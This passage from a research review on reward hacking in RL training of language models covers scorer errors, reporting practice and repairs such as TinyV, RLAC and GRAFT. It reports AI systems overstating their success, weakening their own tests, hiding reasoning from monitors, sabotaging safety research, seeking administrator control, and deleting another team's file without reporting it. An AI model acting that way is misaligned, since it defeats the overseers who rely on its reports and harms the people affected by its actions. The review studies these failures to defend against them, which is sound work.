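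Another approach is to plant a shortcut whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such shortcuts to coding and command-line tasks, so a program can count cheating without a human or model judge. The count covers only the planted shortcuts, so a policy could avoid them and still cheat in other ways.

Any detector works best when its output isn't part of the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning while still cheating.

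### What to report

Other people can judge a result only if they know how the developer measured it. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Model, version and settings; how it extracts answers and how many it can handle; whether it judges whole answers or parts; output limit; the separate grader used for evaluation |
| Scoring errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's outputs at the start and end; whether errors are random; results of attempts to fool the scorer; share of unreadable verdicts |
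| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; best and final checkpoints; success on one attempt and on several; variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model and a check for leaked questions; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward itself is right, as well as the labels behind it |
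| Data | Checks of the reference labels; removal of cheating from any imitation data; the verdicts and code |

They also advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign of healthy training.

Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same correct answers, so naming the checker isn't enough to reproduce a result. Training one Qwen mathematics model on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without the random comparison, almost any reward could have looked effective on that model. Leaked questions may partly explain the gain from random rewards, since the model could reconstruct the rest of more than half the MATH-500 problems when given 60 percent of each.

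Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one set of experiments without reference answers, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent, while the average stayed flat or rose.

The list comes mainly from work on checkable answers. For a claim-level reward, a developer should also report where the claims come from, the formula that combines the verdicts, and the length and claim counts described earlier, because two runs with the same scorer and error rates can still reward quite different answers.

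### When cheating spreads

Keeping a checkpoint that has learned to game its reward can be worse than losing some training by going back to an earlier one, because the policy may have learned more than one trick.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that made it better at reward hacking, then trained it on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. Once cheating succeeded in more than 2 percent of attempts, the model's scores got worse on all six tests of other misconduct. According to Rogero, the misconduct included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

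Learning to cheat most likely caused the change. The documents alone didn't cause it, since misconduct didn't increase in a comparison run that used the same tasks but penalized cheating. Later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the retrained model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

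A habit that appears in 2 percent of answers, the threshold, is also easy to miss. A developer who reads 20 random answers has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it, and would have to read 149 to have a 95 percent chance.

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) adds that the researchers deliberately created a version of Claude that seeks reward, and that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from it.

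When the developer fixes the scorer, a policy that has only learned to write "Official records confirm that" loses its advantage, but one that has learned to work out what the scorer rewards can look for the next weakness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. By Rogero's account, they trained OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training went on.

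It is less clear how far this applies to claim-level rewards. Cheating on a coding task often means tampering with a test, which a model can easily recognize as cheating. A policy that gradually learns to add irrelevant facts may not learn to misbehave more generally. But tests for wider misconduct take little compute compared with a training run, and they should include long tasks with tools as well as conversations.

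Fixing the weakness and continuing to train the same policy is risky. Rogero describes how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then closed the holes and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero argues that the training had reinforced the search for exploits. No one ran a comparison from an earlier checkpoint, so nobody knows whether going back would have prevented the attack.

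### How often released models cheat

The best current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

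| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

The figures for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page, and the rest come from InternetUA's report on the tracker. The range shows that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide a consistent weakness, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent.

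Harder tests have produced much higher cheating rates, though for earlier models. Rogero cites METR, an evaluator, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early set of difficult coding tasks. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any other public model it had tested. Another benchmark Rogero reviews showed that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A rate of 0.8 percent on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra would do when it gets stuck.

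A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which prevents models from memorizing them but not from recognizing them as tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers, succeeding in 2 of 18 documented attempts.

Records of ordinary use avoid this problem. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviors were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case.

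## Making the reward harder to game

Monitoring can show that a reward is faulty, but the right repair depends on the fault. For example, retraining a judge that accepts empty answers does not fix a rubric that never penalizes false claims. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every repair against only one kind of error. Only seven of the 58 studies they reviewed tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each of the seven covered only one task or a few models.

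### Retraining a judge on its failures

A developer can search for strings that fool a judge, label them as failures and train the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi report that *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) found such strings among the judges' own likely outputs. The strings produced false positive rates above 90 percent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Retraining a judge on them cut the mean number of false positives during a policy's training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

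The mean overstates the change in a typical run, since the median fell only from 168 to 40. A new search also found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. A developer would have to repeat the search after each round of retraining, and the policy might still find a new string before the developer does. The training test covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

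It may be easier to choose a scorer that is harder to fool. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9 percent of cases, while classifiers that only return a score resisted them well. In training, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned judge that wrote out its verdicts but did not learn to exploit a classifier.

A developer can also give a vulnerable scorer less influence. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a step-by-step scorer for the whole reward, their policy collapsed. They avoided the hacking by using that scorer only when every response in a group had failed the final-answer check. For factual claims, a developer could similarly use a weak judge only to break ties between responses that a more trusted check scores equally.

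### A second check on rejected answers

Rule-based checks reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that a common mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Many of these used words where the checker expected symbols, or used a different format or notation. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct response for 50 percent of prompts, when the true figure was 35 percent. The policy therefore learned nothing from the 15 percent of prompts where the checker had rejected every correct response.

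TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the rejected answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then returns true or false. Using it made training about 6 percent more expensive. The table shows accuracy after training with and without it:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV (%) |
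|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The general-purpose model's average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. This may understate the benefit, because the original checker graded those tests and could still have rejected correct answers.

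A second check of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it adds its own false positives. Suppose the rules accept 1 percent of wrong answers and reject 20 percent of right ones. The second check then accepts 80 percent of the right answers the rules rejected and 5 percent of the wrong ones. The false negative rate falls from 20 to 4 percent, the false positive rate rises from 1 to about 6 percent, and J, the strength of the training signal under random errors, rises from 0.79 to 0.90. This helps if the new errors are random, but if a phrase can trigger them, the policy can use it to get around the rules on every prompt. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

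### Ensembles and their shared blind spots

Several scorers can judge the same claim, but the rule for combining their verdicts matters. Suppose three scorers make independent errors, each crediting 10 percent of false claims and rejecting 10 percent of true ones:

| Rule for crediting a claim | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer accepts it | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
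| At least two of three accept it | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| All three accept it | 0.1 | 27.1 | 0.73 |

With three scorers, a majority vote handles random errors best. Requiring all three to agree handles them worse than using one scorer, but it blocks any trigger that works on only one or two of them. If "Official records confirm that" makes two scorers wrongly accept a claim, a majority vote credits the claim every time, while the unanimous rule rejects it.

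Combining reward models doesn't help when they all make the same error. For example, an ensemble of models that all favor long answers will favor them too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduced over-optimization of ordinary reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that they didn't eliminate reward hacking, because the members shared some errors.

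When judges share errors, better statistical methods can undo only some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that estimates the judges' common biases before combining their verdicts. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two known trigger strings. In another study, the best way of combining judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither study trained a policy with the combined verdicts.

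### Correcting for known random errors

If a developer knows a scorer's error rates and the errors are random, a correction can remove their average effect without changing the scorer. The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with:

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the false positive rate, b is the false negative rate, and the denominator is J. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a credited response gets 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The scorer credits 80 percent of right responses and 10 percent of wrong ones, so their average corrected rewards are:

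right: (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 1

wrong: (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0

The corrected rewards are right only on average, so a wrong response that the scorer credits still gets 1.29. These errors grow as J shrinks. At J = 0.1, the corrected rewards for a credited and a rejected response differ by ten points.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this rescaling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore either drops the division or divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. A developer could get much the same effect by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty.

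*Noise-corrected GRPO* tested these error rates on grade-school mathematics problems, without the division. A small Qwen model scored 69.4 percent without the correction, 71.2 percent with it and 74.3 percent with error-free rewards, so the correction recovered about a third of the loss. A small Llama model scored 59.8 percent without the correction, 71.0 percent with it and 65.7 percent with error-free rewards. Since the Llama model did better with corrected rewards than with error-free ones, the correction must have helped in some other way, or chance played a part.

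The paper then used real reward models and estimated their error rates from about 1,500 labeled answers. Half of these were correct answers altered to make them wrong, and the altered answers may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes. The gains on mathematics were 2.3 to 6.7 points without the division. With the division, the simple rescaling is mathematically equivalent to no correction, yet in one comparison the rescaling scored 72.8 percent and no correction scored 76.5 percent. Gaps of three or four points between runs may therefore be chance.

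The forward correction changes how much each response counts in the update and needs only the false negative rate, b. One version gives credited responses a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − b). With the error rates above, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right responses then get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.7, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong responses. The weights must be applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them too.

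Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) found that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. They also estimated b during training by having a small model recheck some answers the rules had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10 percent of the rejections was enough. When the scorer rejected right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real scorers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

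More computation doesn't make up for errors in the reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on rewards with random errors and increased the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap with error-free rewards persisted, although theory had predicted that noise would affect only the speed of learning.

#### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

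Both corrections assume that every wrong response has the same chance of earning credit. A wrong reference answer breaks this assumption. Suppose the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 300 metres, and many of the policy's responses give the same figure. The scorer always credits "300 metres" and rejects the correct answer, "330 metres". The backward correction changes their rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.29 and −0.14, which still favors the wrong answer. Error rates averaged over all prompts can't identify the prompts on which wrong answers score higher than correct ones.

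*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes. Several published improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even when it had the true error rates. The backward correction relies on the same assumption, but they don't describe an equivalent test of it.

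Zhu and Kang also explain that models in earlier studies seemed to learn well from entirely wrong labels because some of those labels were right. In one set of supposedly wrong answers, 16.4 percent were correct. Once Zhu and Kang removed such answers, training on the wrong labels did harm. Human annotation errors also lowered performance by 5 to 12 percent on a task that turns questions into database queries. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

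### Adding the claims that the reward leaves out

If a reward doesn't measure a fault, more accurate verdicts won't fix it, and the simplest repair is to add a term that does measure it. Arunkumar and colleagues compared two rewards for explanations of access decisions. When the reward counted only recall, the average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4 during training. With the exact reward, which also counts precision, it fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in one run. The precision term discouraged padding because every irrelevant feature lowered the reward.

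A rubric needs penalties to do the same job, but language models are poor at writing and judging them. A penalty with the wrong sign is worse than a missing one. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with incomplete rubrics caused a gradual decline, while reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Before training, a developer can test each new penalty on two answers that differ only in the fault it penalizes.

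#### Rubrics that change during training

Nobody can list every fault in advance, so some developers add criteria as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy. A language model identifies meaningful differences and turns them into new criteria. If the Eiffel Tower answers started to include the history of the Paris metro, the language model could add a criterion that penalizes facts unrelated to the tower.

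DR Tulu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that researches questions and writes long reports, also learned from rubrics that changed during training. New criteria can come from what the policy has found in its searches and from recent faults in its answers.

These methods still depend on a model detecting the fault. If the model that writes the rubric favors confident but unsupported detail, it may add a criterion that rewards it. A changing rubric also makes the training reward hard to interpret. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 could mean worse answers or stricter criteria, so the developer needs a fixed reference measure.

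#### A critic that looks for the likeliest flaw

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and most checks of a good answer find no errors. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to choose one claim that is probably false, and an outside validator checks only that claim. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed.

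For the Eiffel Tower answer, the critic should pick the claim about the tallest structure. A perfect critic would find a false claim whenever one existed, so the reward would match the all-or-nothing rule without checking every claim. Training the critic alongside the policy lets the critic adapt as the policy's mistakes change. The updates use direct preference optimization on fresh responses, preferring those that passed the check to those that failed.

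Wu and colleagues tested this on biographies. Their main comparison was FactTune-FS, which checks every claim. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies:

| Method | Precision (%) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 86.7 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

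RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks and made fewer errors, though it also gave slightly fewer correct facts. The prompt fixed the number of sentences, which prevented the policy from giving only one safe fact. The test covered 50 people and used FActScore, the same kind of check as in training, so the result doesn't show how the method would score with an independent judge.

The critic may also learn the validator's errors. It earns a reward for picking a true but obscure claim that the validator rejects, and nothing for picking a false claim that the validator accepts. Over time, it could stop picking the false claims that the policy can make without penalty. A developer could look for this by checking random claims as well as the ones the critic picks.

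### Using a small number of trusted labels

It is impossible to tell from a scorer's own verdicts which of the claims it credited are false. Moya and colleagues show that this also limits repairs. Suppose the scorer credits two answers, and one of them is wrong. Making the first answer less likely helps if that answer is the wrong one and does harm otherwise. No method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses.

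When a scorer gives a correct and an incorrect answer the same reward, a trusted check of either one can show which is correct. Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted responses and use the resulting labels to estimate a parameter change that makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely. They add this change to the ordinary training update. At the current policy, the correction works if it is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward's effect on the update. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the scorer's reward while correctness fell, and adding the audit-based correction reversed the decline. The theory assumes that the scorer never rejects a correct response, which is true of few claim scorers.

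The choice of which answers to label matters. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Getting trusted labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose problems at random. Developers of a claim scorer could sensibly target credited claims that share a phrase or format that has recently become common.

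Developers can do some audits before training. In Zhang's programming experiment, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Another project in Gupta and Joshi's survey tightened the graders for agents that use tools, which cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering task success.

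#### How often to use a trusted scorer

A developer could also use a trusted scorer for entire training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted errors. When they used the exact scorer every 10 steps, runs that had stalled without it only learned more slowly. They had to use it every 2 steps to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

With a trusted check every 10 steps, the trigger still earns reward on 90 percent of steps. With a check every 2 steps, it earns reward on only half, and policies in the earlier tests didn't learn a trigger that worked half the time.

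Checking this often would take a lot of work for long answers. The run that trained a policy to ground its answers in evidence needed about 300,000 scorer calls. Using a trusted scorer at every tenth step would replace about 30,000 of them, and at every second step about 150,000. At two minutes per call, people would need 1,000 or 5,000 hours, respectively. A stronger model could make these calls instead, but then its errors would matter. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems with an exact scorer, so their intervals indicate the scale of the problem but aren't settings to copy.

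### Slowing over-optimisation

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it can be too small to stop the policy from learning a trigger that is already common. Before training, the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of responses in the arithmetic experiment. Using it every time would take a KL divergence of at least 2.1 nats. With β at 0.04, and the penalty subtracted directly from the reward, this minimum lowers the reward by 0.08, far less than a successful trigger can add. For a phrase that started in one response in a million, the penalty would be at least 0.55. The penalty therefore protects better against rare triggers, which the policy was less likely to discover anyway.

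In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training earlier. Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint but doesn't repair the reward, so the same decline can follow if the developer resumes from that checkpoint with the same scorer. Both methods mainly give the developer time to find the fault in the reward.

Another approach is to make the reward rise less at high scores. A cap stops the rise abruptly. If a coverage reward is capped at 0.8, an answer with four of the five required facts gets the same reward as one with all five. This removes the incentive to guess the fifth fact, but also the incentive to include it when the policy could state it correctly. T-Tech's support agent shows the risk, because a larger retrieval bonus seemed to bring the reward to its cap before the answers were good enough.

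A smooth alternative is to subtract the starting model's score from the response's score, both given by an ordinary reward model, and pass the difference through the logistic function. Differences of 1, 3 and 10 points become rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and almost 1. Raising the difference from 3 to 10 therefore adds less than 0.05 to the reward, which limits how much a model can gain from an extreme scoring error.

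GRPO undoes part of the effect of reshaping because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the starting model, the best one has an advantage of 1.34 without reshaping and 0.92 with it. A developer who reshapes the reward to restrain training should therefore consider dropping the division too. Reshaping also leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so if a reward model scores a flattering answer above an accurate one, reshaping won't correct that. Fein and colleagues propose correcting specific biases in a reward model after it has been trained, which could change the order.

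### Removing what a model learned from cheating

Subtracting reward when a monitor detects a hack also favors any version of the hack that the monitor misses. Rewarding the model separately for confessing can reveal such hacks without changing the answer's reward, but the answer's reward still reinforces them.

Some fixes change how the policy learns from a suspicious response. Gupta and Joshi identify a pattern in the policy's internal activity that accompanies shortcuts, then lower the advantage of responses where the pattern is strong. On programming tasks where Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own tests, this cut cheating from 99.9 to 24.9 percent and raised the share of tasks it solved from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. The experiment covered only one kind of exploit.

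In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to confine the cheating to parameters they can delete. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model. Both are active while the policy writes its responses. An ordinary response updates both sets, but a response that the monitor flags updates only the "forget" set, at double strength. After training, the researchers remove the forget set and keep the other one.

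The monitor's verdict doesn't change a flagged response's reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding detection. GRAFT also trains the model part of the time with the forget set switched off, usually on a separate task that offers no way to cheat. This helps the model work without the parameters it will lose.

#### What the tests found

The main experiment used a number puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given integers into a target value and return both a solution and a program to test it. The reward required only that the solution pass the returned test, so the model could cheat by weakening the test or changing the puzzle. The monitor caught one trick, which was to replace the test with one that always passes.

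| Training method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Trivial tests on most attempts |
| Penalty for detected cheating | No trivial tests, but another trick on about 26 percent of attempts |
| Both parameter sets, no use of the monitor, one set removed | About 22 percent |
| GRAFT | Close to zero |

Before the researchers removed the forget set, the GRAFT model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, its solve rate when cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought the penalty worked perfectly.

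A smaller experiment used wording tricks closer to those that fool claim scorers. A model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what color a banana is. The faulty reward was higher for answers containing words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor did not detect "indeed", so penalizing detected words taught the model to use it consistently. GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected hacking across six such tasks. To preserve performance, this version of GRAFT penalized flagged responses during the part of training when the forget set was off.

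It isn't clear why removing what the model learned from detected hacks also removes undetected ones. In the number puzzle, the model found a trick that earned reward, so it had less incentive to explore others. That can't explain the tasks in which both kinds appeared throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest, on limited evidence, that the forget set may already contain what the model needs for undetected hacks, so learning those hacks changes the other set less.

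GRAFT can fail if the undetected hack has little in common with the detected one. It can also fail if the policy starts cheating on every attempt, because there are then no honest responses to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and disappear with it, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single responses and programmed monitors. A separate test trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions. Nobody has yet tried GRAFT with a rubric scorer or with a language model as the monitor, which would make less regular mistakes than missing a word.

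### Which repair fits which fault

| Fault | Repair | Tested inside reinforcement learning? | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that fool the judge | Retrain the judge on them | Yes, one policy and judge | Strings that the search missed |
| Correct answers rejected | Recheck rejections, as in TinyV | Yes | False positives, including the second checker's own |
| Different errors in different scorers | Ensemble of reward models | Yes | Shared blind spots |
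| Correlated errors in a panel of judges | Statistical correction for shared bias | No | Most of the lost independence |
| Random errors at known rates | Backward or forward correction | Yes | Errors that follow the model's mistakes |
| Wrong reference answers | Check the labels again | Yes | Labels that nobody rechecks |
| No cost for irrelevant claims | Add a precision term or penalties | Yes | Faults that no term covers |
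| New faults during training | Update the rubric | Yes | Faults that the rubric writer misses or likes |
| Too many claims to check | RLAC's critic | Yes, with preference updates on fresh responses | The validator's errors and missing facts |
| Unknown accepted errors | Selective audits | Yes, including one language-model experiment | Errors unlike the audited ones |
| Triggers that cause a stall or collapse | Regular steps with a trusted scorer | Yes, on arithmetic | The trigger itself |
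| Over-optimisation | KL penalty or early stopping | Yes | The faulty reward |
| Extreme scores | Cap or reshape the reward | Yes, a cap within T-Tech's larger reward | Wrong rankings below the cap |
| Hacks that a monitor partly detects | GRAFT | Yes, up to 8 billion parameters | Hacks unlike the detected ones |
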